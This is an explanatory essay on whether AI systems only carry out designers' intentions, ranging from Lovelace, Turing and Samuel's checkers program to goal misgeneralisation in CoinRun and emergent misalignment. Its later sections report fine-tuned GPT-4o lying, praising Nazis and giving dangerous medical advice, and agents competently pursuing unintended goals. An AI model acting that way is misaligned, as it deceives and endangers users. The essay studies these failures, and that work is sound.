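# Do AI systems only carry out their designers' intentions, and is automation limited to automatable tasks?

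## What do the two claims say?

Two claims recur in arguments about what machines can do. The first is that an AI system only carries out its designers' intentions, and the second is that automation is limited to automatable tasks. Both predate electronic computers. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), the English mathematician Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote, "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

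Both claims can be read into that sentence. Stressing "order" suggests that the machine does only what people order, while stressing "know how" suggests that it can do only what people know procedures for. Strictly, the sentence is a promise rather than a limit, since it doesn't contain the word "only". Readers tend to supply the word themselves. *To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it* (Cristianini, 2023), for example, puts "only" in front of the quotation before arguing that today's machines have passed the limit. The limit comes from the surrounding text. Lovelace wrote just before the sentence that the engine has no pretensions "to originate anything", and just after it that the engine cannot anticipate mathematical truths. An earlier note describes the engine's powers as "co-extensive with our knowledge of the laws of analysis itself".

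Lovelace's notes also contain qualifications that short quotations leave out. People had to know the procedure, but nobody needed to know the answer or to have ever worked it out. Lovelace hoped the engine would settle values on which astronomers disagreed. The published calculations matched exactly on only 101 of about 295 coefficients describing the moon's motion. She also saw that an instruction could differ from what the person giving it wanted. Punched cards carried the engine's instructions, and even with a faultless mechanism "the cards may give it wrong orders". She thought the engine might compose music, provided someone could express the relations between pitched sounds as operations it could perform. Alan Turing replied to her in 1950 that computers took him by surprise all the time, as Sylvie Delacroix recounts in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021).

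James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), gives a current version of the first claim: "Machines don't have intent. They have instructions." Lewis attributes a machine's errors to instructions that someone wrote badly or did not think through. Lewis argues that even a program that plans its own actions and writes the code for them is ultimately carrying out human instructions.

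The economist Brad DeLong stated the second claim in a 2019 article for Project Syndicate: "robots cannot do what humans cannot tell them to do". The World Economic Forum also published the article, as *These are the jobs robots can't do*. DeLong bases the claim on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell.

### Written programs and trained models

Both claims rest on a picture of a machine as something that follows instructions a person wrote down. This picture fits a written program exactly, because a programmer states each step and the computer executes it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain the scope of the European Union's AI Act, give the example of a database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. The guidelines exclude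 such software from the legal definition of AI because people alone defined its rules. But they count some hand-built systems as AI, including early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that specialists encoded. A claim about all AI systems therefore has to hold both for systems whose rules people wrote and for systems that learned.

A trained model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training automatically changes these numbers until the formula does well on a set of examples. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer, such as a person's label marking an email as spam. Most of today's prominent systems are neural networks, in which a very large number of weights link simple units arranged in layers. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design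 the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

Reinforcement learning trains a system with a score, called the reward, instead of right answers. The system tries actions, and training makes the actions that led to a higher reward more likely. To train a robot arm to grasp objects, for example, someone supplies a number that goes up when the grip succeeds, rather than the correct joint angles at each moment.

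A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Developers usually train the model further with examples and reinforcement learning so that it answers requests.

An agent is an AI system, now usually a language model, that takes a series of actions with tools such as a browser or an email account to reach a goal. Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, contrasts agents with older software by how much of the method a person has to specify. To get a payroll file from an ordinary program, someone had to spell out the query, the checks, the format and the destination, whereas an agent may be told only "Resolve this ticket".

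### From a wish to an act

There are five layers between what somebody wants and what a machine does, and a spam filter has all of them.

| Layer | What it is | In a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | What the people who build or commission a system want it to do, whether or not they wrote it down | Keep junk out of the inbox and lose nothing the user wants |
| Specification | The written form of that wish: code, instructions, a score or a set of tests | A collection of emails that people have sorted into "spam" and "not spam" |
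| Reward | The number that training pushes the system to increase | The share of those emails that the filter sorts correctly |
| Policy | The rule, learned or written, by which the system turns situations into actions | A weight for each word, and a threshold above which mail goes to the junk folder |
| Behaviour | What the system does in an actual situation | Moving this morning's message to the junk folder |

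Other sources make some of the same distinctions. The European Commission separates a system's objectives from its intended purpose. The objectives are internal to the system and may arise from the training data without anyone stating them, while the intended purpose is the use its provider has in mind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate headings for defining a system's purpose, building the system, and checking that it works as specified.

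*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a spam filter that the programmer Paul Graham built both ways, which makes the gaps easy to see. He first spent about six months writing rules by hand. Such a filter has no reward, and the code is both its specification and its policy. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, along with 1.2% of his legitimate mail. Further rules helped, but the last few percent of spam was very hard to recognise, and stricter rules caught more legitimate messages. The gap here is mostly between intention and specification. It is the same kind of error as Lovelace's wrong card, and a programmer can look for it by reading the code.

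Graham then tried statistics. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each token (here a word, a number mixed with letters, or a scrap of formatting code) occurred in each pile. If a token occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate ones, its spam probability is

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

with each of the two terms capped at 1 and the result kept between 0.01 and 0.99. For a new message the filter takes the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5. It multiplies the fifteen values of p together, does the same with the fifteen values of 1 − p, and divides the first product by the sum of the two. Anything above 0.9 counts as spam. In Graham's mail "madam" had a probability of 0.99 and "shortest" one of 0.047, so a message with no other telling words would score about 0.83 and reach the inbox.

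On Graham's own mail, this filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate messages. One of its best indicators of spam was "ff0000", the code for bright red text. Graham wrote the procedure for counting tokens, which derived the list of telling tokens from his mail.

A spam filter's specification can differ from the intention behind it because people disagree about what spam is. One subscriber may want a newsletter that another considers junk. Graham's remedy was to give each user a personal filter and two delete buttons, one of them for spam, so that the user's own sorting would define spam. But a user who presses the wrong button in a hurry still produces labels that don't match what they want.

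The reward can then depart from the specification, because labels show which messages are spam but not how much each mistake matters. Graham reckoned that for most users, losing a real message is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. Suppose one filter lets through ten spams and loses no real messages, while another lets through no spam but loses eight real messages. A reward that counts correctly sorted messages ranks the second filter higher, because it makes eight errors rather than ten. The user prefers the first, because losing eight real messages is about as bad as receiving eighty spams. Graham's filter computes its probabilities directly from the counts, so it has no reward in the strict sense, but he had to make the same correction by hand. The 2 in the formula does this by doubling the weight of evidence from legitimate mail.

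A policy, too, can do well on the examples for reasons nobody intended. Many different word lists would sort the same 8,000 messages about equally well, and any such list will include some words by accident. "Enter" counted heavily towards spam because it appeared in instructions for unsubscribing, and it still counted in messages that used it innocently. "Republic" scored high because it appeared in a common kind of scam letter, and then happened to help catch an unrelated spam. A policy's overall score does not show which of its indicators are sound.

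Finally, a fixed policy may have to handle mail unlike the mail it was based on. One spam got past Graham's filter, even though the arithmetic was right, because it happened to be full of words he used himself: the names of programming languages, and "Morris", a friend's name. Spammers also change their wording on purpose, so Graham wanted the counts updated as new mail arrived.

### What "it only does what its designers intended" can mean

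People use the first claim in at least three ways, and a single bad result shows how they differ. Suppose a trained email filter puts a job offer in the junk folder and the user never sees it.

On the *intention reading*, the designers wanted the system to do everything it does. For the job offer, this would mean that somebody wanted the filter to hide it, or to hide messages like it.

The *causal reading* is weaker. It requires only that every act follow from what people built and set up: the code, the training data, the reward, the tools and the permissions. On this reading, the lost job offer is the designers' doing because it resulted from their examples and their threshold, whatever they had hoped for. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) uses this reading in its premise that AI agents "act within parameters set by people". Trent uses it too, arguing that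 where a deployed system took an action, a human created the conditions for it.

The *responsibility reading* is about who must answer for the act, and perhaps pay, which is a question for law and ethics more than for computer science. The economist John Quiggin (2026) took this position in *We don't need to panic about AI*, after an AI agent breached a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Quiggin argues that either the person who typed the prompt or the company that produced the software made a mistake, and that if nobody can tell which, each should be liable for the full loss. Quiggin also admits that nobody can inspect the hundreds of billions of parameters in a large model and work out why an agent acted as it did. This kind of liability does not depend on anyone having wanted the breach, just as a dog's owner may owe damages for a bite they did not want.

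Lewis's article for CEPA moves between these readings within a page. It first denies that machines have intent, then traces their acts to human instructions, and finally holds the people who design and build AI responsible for what it does. The denial of intent is separate from all three readings, because the acts of a machine with no intentions of its own might match its designers' intentions or nobody's. Lewis accepts this in practice, acknowledging that an instruction someone failed to think through can lead to a result that person did not want.

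### What "only automatable tasks" can mean

The second claim is a *tautology* if "automatable" just means "able to be done by a machine". Machines can then do all automatable tasks and no others by definition, so no invention could count against the claim. It also doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular job, such as driving a lorry or drafting a contract, is safe from automation.

It can also stand for a *fixed list*, like the one in the World Economic Forum article. DeLong sorts human work into ten categories, from moving objects with one's body to inventing solutions to complex problems. He judged that machines had taken over or were taking over six of them, and that "over the next few generations" people would keep the other four: thinking critically, overseeing other people, providing human connection, and translating human whims into a language machines can understand. A list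 like this can be tested directly, since a machine that does the work of one of those four categories counts against it.

The claim can instead set a *limit by a stated criterion*, a property that a task must have before a machine can do it. DeLong's main criterion is that people can turn the knowledge a task requires into explicit commands. On this argument, human connection stays with people because it draws on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. A critic can deny either that machines need the property or that the task lacks it.

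The same article also uses other criteria without noting the change. One is that automation needs fully controlled conditions, and another is cost. The article illustrates cost with an example from the labour economist David Autor. Car factories use robots to install windshields, but repair shops employ technicians to replace broken ones, because no robot of the time could match the technicians' adaptability at a worthwhile price. "Automatable" therefore always needs a qualifier, since a task may be automatable in principle, with present technique, or at a worthwhile cost. A robot that replaced windshields well at ten times a technician's wage would meet the first two conditions but not the third, so repair shops would still hire technicians.

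## Can a machine do something its programmer did not put into it?

If a machine only carries out orders, those orders must in some sense already contain everything it does. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued over this idea between 1950 and 1960, when the first learning programs were running, and people still use their arguments in debates about language models.

### Turing's replies to Lovelace

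Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated Lovelace's remark as an objection to the idea that machines could think. He agreed that the evidence she had gave her no reason to believe a machine could learn, but he thought the Analytical Engine might have been able to learn anyway. It was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learned.

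Turing then considered two variants of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, largely because he was hasty in working out what they would do. He might assume that two voltages were equal, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result of the experiment.

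This answer is weak on its own, since it puts the surprise down to Turing's haste. His better point is that people expect not to be surprised because they wrongly assume that a mind presented with a fact grasps all its consequences at once. A person can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon without learning how to win. Working out consequences takes effort, and a machine that does the work can give people results they did not have, as Lovelace herself hoped the engine would do for the moon's motion.

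Turing set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. Turing wrote every instruction in that program, so unpredictable output does not prove that something other than the programmer was its source.

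His third reply was that a machine could learn. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he reckoned that sixty people might need fifty years to write a program that imitated an adult mind. He suggested writing a much simpler program, one that imitated a child's mind, and educating it. Part of the education could use reward and punishment signals, which would make the events just before them more or less likely to recur. Turing built one such machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

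Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. He thought this made it sound strange to say that machines can do only what we know how to order them to do. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that learning machines are the key to understanding Turing's answer to Lovelace. They answer her more directly than his point about being surprised by machines. "Know how to order" refers to the programmer's knowledge, and the teacher of a learning machine does not know the procedure it ends up following.

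Turing also addressed an apparent paradox about machines that learn. A machine's rules of operation describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, so it seems that learning could not change them. He replied that those rules stay fixed, while learning changes lesser, temporary rules. He compared this arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. The comparison is apt because the people who wrote the Constitution established how laws are made without deciding which laws would later be passed.

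### Is surprise only in the observer?

Turing expected a critic to say that when a machine surprised him, the surprise came from a "creative mental act" of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether the source is a person, a book or a machine. That is true, and it puts people and machines on the same footing, but it doesn't make surprise a sign of originality in either. For example, a lottery draw surprises nearly everyone who watches it, but they don't think the machine drawing the numbers is original.

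In *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, Delacroix uses this gap to defend Lovelace. She argues that Turing changed the subject when he turned a remark about originating things into a question about surprise. Her example is AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016. No expert had anticipated the value of its "move 37", which made experts reconsider their understanding of the game. Yet it was one of many moves the rules allowed, and its significance came from the assumptions it upset. Delacroix calls the move "generative" rather than original. It needed only operational autonomy, the kind that a pupil has after mastering long division. Originality would need creative autonomy, which she describes as the ability to interpret a set of expectations and make them one's own.

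Her distinction may well be right about the word "originate", but it does little to support the claim that machines do only what people put into them, because on her account AlphaGo's designers had not put the move into the program. No expert had seen the move's value, and the program found it after a sophisticated learning process.

### Wiener's thesis and Samuel's refutation

Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. He argued that machines already go beyond their designers in some respects, which could make them both effective and dangerous.

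Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning machine also reviews the record of past games to find the weighting that would have best matched the wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. People who had played against the machines told him that they showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy.

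The article's other arguments do not depend on learning. In one, about speed, Wiener granted that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they built, but this could happen long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also argued that as programming becomes more automatic, designers and operators understand less about the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions. They might then be able to stop a machine but lack the information to know that they should.

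Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, on Today in Science History, reproduces the core of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what has been put into it, except when it malfunctions. He wrote that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

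So the author of Wiener's best example denied that it was an example.

### What Samuel wrote and what play supplied

Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes the program in enough detail to check both men's accounts. The program looked ahead, usually at least three moves in the opening and never more than twenty, counting each side's moves separately. It scored the positions it reached and worked backwards from them, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. It then played the move with the best guaranteed score.

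The score was a weighted sum of features of the position:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Each feature measured the difference between the two sides in some respect, such as mobility. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features. The program used 16 at a time and replaced those that proved uninformative with others from the list. Samuel handled one further feature, the advantage in pieces, separately. He fixed its sign so that the program always counted having more pieces than the opponent as good, whatever happened in play.

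The other weights came from games between two copies of the program. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights after each move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had collected a set number of black marks for losing, usually three, the program cut Alpha's largest weight to zero, on the assumption that the adjustments were not improving its play.

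Nobody graded Alpha's individual moves, so Samuel made the program compare its own scores. It saved its score for a position, then a move later calculated another by looking ahead from the new position. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and the features that had counted in the position's favour needed more weight; if it was lower, the features that had counted against the position did. The program therefore kept a correlation for each feature, roughly an average of +1 each time the feature's contribution had the same sign as the change in score and −1 each time it had the opposite sign.

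A simplified version with two adjustable features, mobility and control of the centre, shows how this could change a move. Suppose the pieces are level, so the fixed feature adds nothing, and both weights start at 1. After 100 comparisons, mobility has matched the change in score 75 times and centre control 60 times. Their correlations are 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Samuel's rule divided the larger correlation by the smaller, rounded down to a whole number *n*, and made the weight of the feature with the larger correlation 2ⁿ times the other. Since 0.5 / 0.2 is 2.5, *n* is 2 and mobility gets four times the weight of centre control.

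| Position after | Centre control | Mobility | Score at the start (weights 1 and 1) | Score after play (weights 1 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | +3 | −1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Move B | 0 | +1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

At the start the program plays A, and after learning it plays B. Samuel wrote the method for measuring each feature, the search through possible moves, and the rule that turns correlations into weights. But the 4 came from the program's play, not from Samuel, and the choice between the two moves depends on it.

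The real program learned fast but erratically. In a first series of 28 games between Alpha and Beta, its play went from extremely poor to what Samuel called "a better-than-average player". At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Two of them lost the top place and later regained it with their signs reversed, so the program counted against a position what it had earlier counted in its favour. Learning became much more stable after Samuel revised the procedure. He concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program.

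Samuel's checkers program beat him but had not mastered the game. In his sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, an improved program still could not outplay masters. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel admitted that even players below master level had found ways to lead the later program into lines it played very badly. He called its ability to improve "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the procedure. These weaknesses do not refute Wiener's thesis, since he claimed only that machines exceed some of their designers' limitations.

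### Are the machine's intentions derived from the programmer's?

Samuel's reply to Wiener holds up well for the program's goal, since that goal, so far as the program had one, came from Samuel. He noted in his 1959 paper that reversing the sign of the piece advantage would make the program play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Learning would not correct this. It would only make the program better at giving its pieces away. Samuel described the sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

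The argument is weaker for everything below the goal. On a generous reading, a "subsidiary intention" is a means to something the programmer wants. Samuel wanted the program to win, and mobility helps it win, so a high weight on mobility serves his purpose even though he never chose that weight. But the same rules also gave the program weak openings, and after 28 games it still couldn't win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner. Those failures derive from Samuel's rules just as the good moves do, and he intended none of them. If a positive weight on a feature and its later reversal to a negative weight both count as Samuel's derived intention, then anything the program did would have counted.

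Determinism, the idea that a machine's present state and its inputs fix what it does next, supports Samuel's conclusion only on the causal reading of the claim about designers, on which every act follows from what people built and set up. If someone ran his program twice from the same starting point and with the same games, it would end up with the same weights. This doesn't support the intention reading, because people don't intend everything they cause. Someone who plants a tree for its shade may also get roots in the drains, which the planting caused but the planter didn't intend.

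Some of what went into the program also came from people other than Samuel. It played human opponents and followed published games between strong players, in which he chose neither side's moves. Turing thought it wise to include a random element in a learning machine. This would make the machine nondeterministic, but nobody would say that a move chosen partly at random was therefore less derived from the programmer's intentions, or more the machine's own. Whether a machine is deterministic is a separate question from whether its acts are intended.

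The argument may also prove too much. If a machine cannot be original because its abilities come from its programmer, then people cannot be original either, since they get their abilities from genes they did not choose and from teachers who had plans for them. Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977), an article adapted from an early anthology on AI, quotes a researcher who draws this parallel. The researcher calls it "indubitably true" that computers can do only what their programs tell them, but says that this supports none of the conclusions people usually draw from it. A human being can think, learn and create because of a biological program and the changes that experience makes to it, and if a computer ever does these things, it will do them because of a program too.

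Samuel had an answer to this parallel. He wrote in 1960 that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people's actions "are as mechanical as the machine's". He accepted that the argument would apply to people if they were mechanical, but he denied that they were. His answer makes a claim about checkers programs depend on an unsettled question about free will. It also leaves out a position that many philosophers hold, that a person's actions can have complete physical causes and still express a real will. Even if Samuel was right that people have wills and machines do not, a machine without a will can still do something nobody intended.

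He could instead have contrasted genes, which have no purposes, with a programmer, who deliberately sets a goal that the program cannot exchange for another. Fung (2025) defends Lovelace in roughly this way in *Against Machine Originality*, a student paper from Simon Fraser University. Fung argues that ChatGPT's apparent originality extends human design because people chose its data, training processes and feedback. Children also learn from what others give them, but Fung replies that they can revise their goals and shift their interests, whereas people decide what counts as a better answer from ChatGPT.

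Fung's account of who sets the standard matches the give-away game. But Fung also concludes that a machine's learning is "fully determined" by its design, parameters and feedback, on the grounds that people set the scope and limits of the learning in advance. People can set those limits without deciding what happens within them. Samuel set the list of features and the goal of winning, but the weights still came from play. Similarly, a human composer commissioned to write a string quartet has no say over the instruments or the length, but can still write an original piece.

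Samuel's reply also does not address Wiener's worry about speed. The bottle factory has no goal of its own and does exactly what its program calls for, but it still ruins its owner. Wiener had once been closer to Samuel's view. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes him as writing in 1952 that the dangers of the machine were merely those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought that Wiener later developed an almost paranoid obsession with automation, and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified.

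The details of the program favour Samuel on the question of control. Wiener said that learning machines which beat their programmers "most definitely escape" from completely effective control. Yet even when Samuel could no longer beat his program, and perhaps could not foresee its moves, he could still stop it, return it to an earlier condition or change its settings by hand whenever the learning went wrong.

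### The Lovelace Test

Whether a machine has originated something might depend on what its programmer understands, if it does not depend on what the programmer intended. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) proposed a test based on this idea in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They meant it to replace the Turing Test, which a machine passes by convincing people in conversation that it is human. They thought the Turing Test encouraged builders to rely on tricks.

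Bringsjord, in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, gives the definition. An artificial agent A, designed by a human H, passes if it meets three conditions:

1. A produces an output *o*.
2. The output results from processes that A can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced *o*.

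*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, gives a fuller version of the third condition, in which the explanation must appeal to the agent's architecture, knowledge base and core functions. H may take any reasonable amount of time to explain. In Bringsjord's example, a researcher called Jones builds a story-writing program. If the program produces a stunning story and can produce others as good, and Jones cannot explain how, people should at least provisionally regard the program as creative. The output could also be a conversation or a mathematical proof.

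Samuel's checkers program fails this test. He could print its 16 weights, trace the tree of moves it had examined, and show why one move scored highest. This would be tedious, but it would explain the program's choice by any standard.

Whether the designers of a large neural network can explain its output depends on what counts as an explanation. They can describe the architecture, the training data and the rule that adjusted the weights, and in principle they can list every multiplication that led to a given output. If that is enough, no computer program will ever pass the test. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the criticism that anyone able to build the agent could, with enough time, also explain what it produced. Even learning systems would fail, because their builders could work out what data the output required.

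Suppose instead that an explanation must give the reason for this particular output in terms a person can follow. Many trained models would then easily count as creative, but for the wrong reason. A network that mistakes a holiday photograph for a tax form would qualify every time it repeated the mistake, as long as its designers could not say why. It would also stop counting as creative if researchers later found a way to trace the mistake, even though the network itself had not changed.

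*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) treats systems that generate text or images after learning from unlabelled examples as closer to passing. It also requires a system to be able to tell itself apart from its creator and claim the work as its own, which the original definition does not. This requirement would be hard to apply to a language model, which can easily produce the sentence "I wrote this" with or without any self-recognition.

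Bringsjord discussed opaque models in *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an interview published by Mind Matters, the Walter Bradley Center's news site. He agreed that they are black boxes and that defenders of AI could say they meet one of his criteria, but he denied that they pass. He said that AlphaGo and lane-keeping software learn to approximate mathematically simple functions, and that people know what those functions are even when they cannot follow how the machine arrived at them. Go is a finite game, so a method of perfect play exists in principle. A good novel would impress him, once he had checked that nobody had stored its passages in the machine beforehand.

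Bringsjord's reply changes the test from how a machine produced its output, which is what the third condition is about, to how hard the task is. Under his revised standard, no move in Go could count, even one that overturned what experts believed about the game. This may be a reasonable standard for creativity, but it no longer depends on whether the designer can explain the output.

Dependence on what people know may not be a defect in every such criterion. In *The Epistemic Limitation Criterion of Machine Intelligence*, Cao argues that people can properly attribute intelligence to a machine only if they have limited knowledge of how it works. Cao cites two thought experiments in which readers tend to see no intelligence. In Blockhead, a machine holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. In the Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following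 a rule book. In both, the reader can see exactly how the answers are produced. Cao's explanation is that limited knowledge forces people to describe a machine's behaviour in human terms. If so, the criterion is about when people will call a machine intelligent, and it cannot show that the machine did something its makers had not put there.

Riedl's solution was to remove the designer from the test. In Lovelace 2.0, a human evaluator chooses a kind of work and sets constraints on it, a referee rules out demands that would be unrealistic for an average person, and the evaluator adds constraints until the machine fails. One of his examples is a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. No story generator could pass in 2014, but today's language models write such stories on request. A high score is good evidence of what a machine can do, but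 no evidence about whether the machine or its makers originated the story, because the test no longer includes the explanation condition that addressed this.

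## How does training produce behaviour that nobody specified?

Samuel wrote the learning rules for his checkers program, and the program set its weights by playing games. Developers of neural networks similarly choose a learning rule and leave the weights to training, but these networks have billions of weights and use a different rule, gradient descent. Even a model with only two weights shows how gradient descent can settle a question that the designer left open.

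### Gradient descent with two weights

Gradient descent repeats four steps:

1. The model computes an output for a training example from its current weights.
2. A formula called the loss turns the gap between that output and the right answer into a number.
3. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Together these slopes are the gradient.
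4. The training program moves each weight a small distance against its slope, which lowers the loss.

Suppose a designer wants a model's output to follow feature 1 of its input and ignore feature 2. The model is

output = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2)

In every training example, the two features happen to be equal. When both are 1, the right answer is 1, and when both are 0, it is 0. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope for each weight is the error (the output minus the right answer) times that weight's feature. Both weights start at zero, and each step subtracts a quarter of a weight's slope from that weight.

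For the input (1, 1), the first output is 0, so the error is −1. Both slopes are −1, and both weights rise by 0.25. The examples with two zeros never change the weights, because their slopes are zero.

| Steps on (1, 1) | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
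| Many | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The trained model gets every training example right. But for the new input (1, 0) it gives 0.5, where the designer wanted 1.

Nobody chose that split. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training examples perfectly, including 1 and 0, which the designer wanted, and 0 and 1, which leave out the feature that matters. Because the two features are equal throughout training, training always changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If training had started from 0.6 and 0, it would have ended at 0.8 and 0.2, and the model would have output 0.8 for the new input.

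The data leave the policy *underdetermined*, meaning that several policies fit them equally well. Here the starting weights determine which one training reaches. In a large network, the architecture, the step size and the order of the examples can also affect the result. The designer could rule out the other policies by adding the example (1, 0) with the answer 1, since only the weights 1 and 0 fit both that and the original data. But the designer first has to notice that the two features can have different values.

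### The coin at the end of the level

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system behaves as intended in training, then competently pursues a different goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged the obstacles, so it had kept its skill. Lack of practice is an unlikely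 explanation, because *CoinRun* (2023) reports training agents for the same test on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps.

"Get the coin" and "go right" correspond to the two features that were always equal. A further test showed that training had produced more than "go right". The system had an actor that picked moves and a critic that estimated the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. A single training run with one reward had given the actor and the critic different substitutes for the coin.

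Another experiment rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A third experiment rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless.

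A stuck or confused agent would also score badly in a new level, so the researchers needed a way to distinguish it from one pursuing the wrong goal. They used an agent's path to calculate the probability that it was heading for some goal rather than following a fixed pattern of moves with no goal. In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be and 0.07 for one that got stuck after starting from a new place. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the evidence is the agent's behaviour.

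Goal misgeneralisation differs from a faulty reward, which gives a high score to behaviour nobody wanted. The CoinRun reward was correct, because an agent that ran past the coin earned nothing. It would have exposed the failure at once if training had included levels where this happened. One could fairly call the training levels an incomplete part of the specification, since a correct reward can only correct an agent in the situations where someone applies it.

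Once the researchers knew what to vary, they could greatly improve the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In the maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the target over quite a large region before the agent stopped using location as a guide. They could not tell from the method beforehand how much variation would be enough.

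### Narrow training with broad effects

The CoinRun agents learned one game from scratch, but a language model has already learned a great deal of behaviour when developers fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on a narrow set can change the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues found the best-known case in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the training examples as requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

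Betley's team used two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second control is more informative because its code was identical to the code in the main dataset. Betley and colleagues suggested that it didn't cause broad misalignment because a well-meaning assistant could have given those answers.

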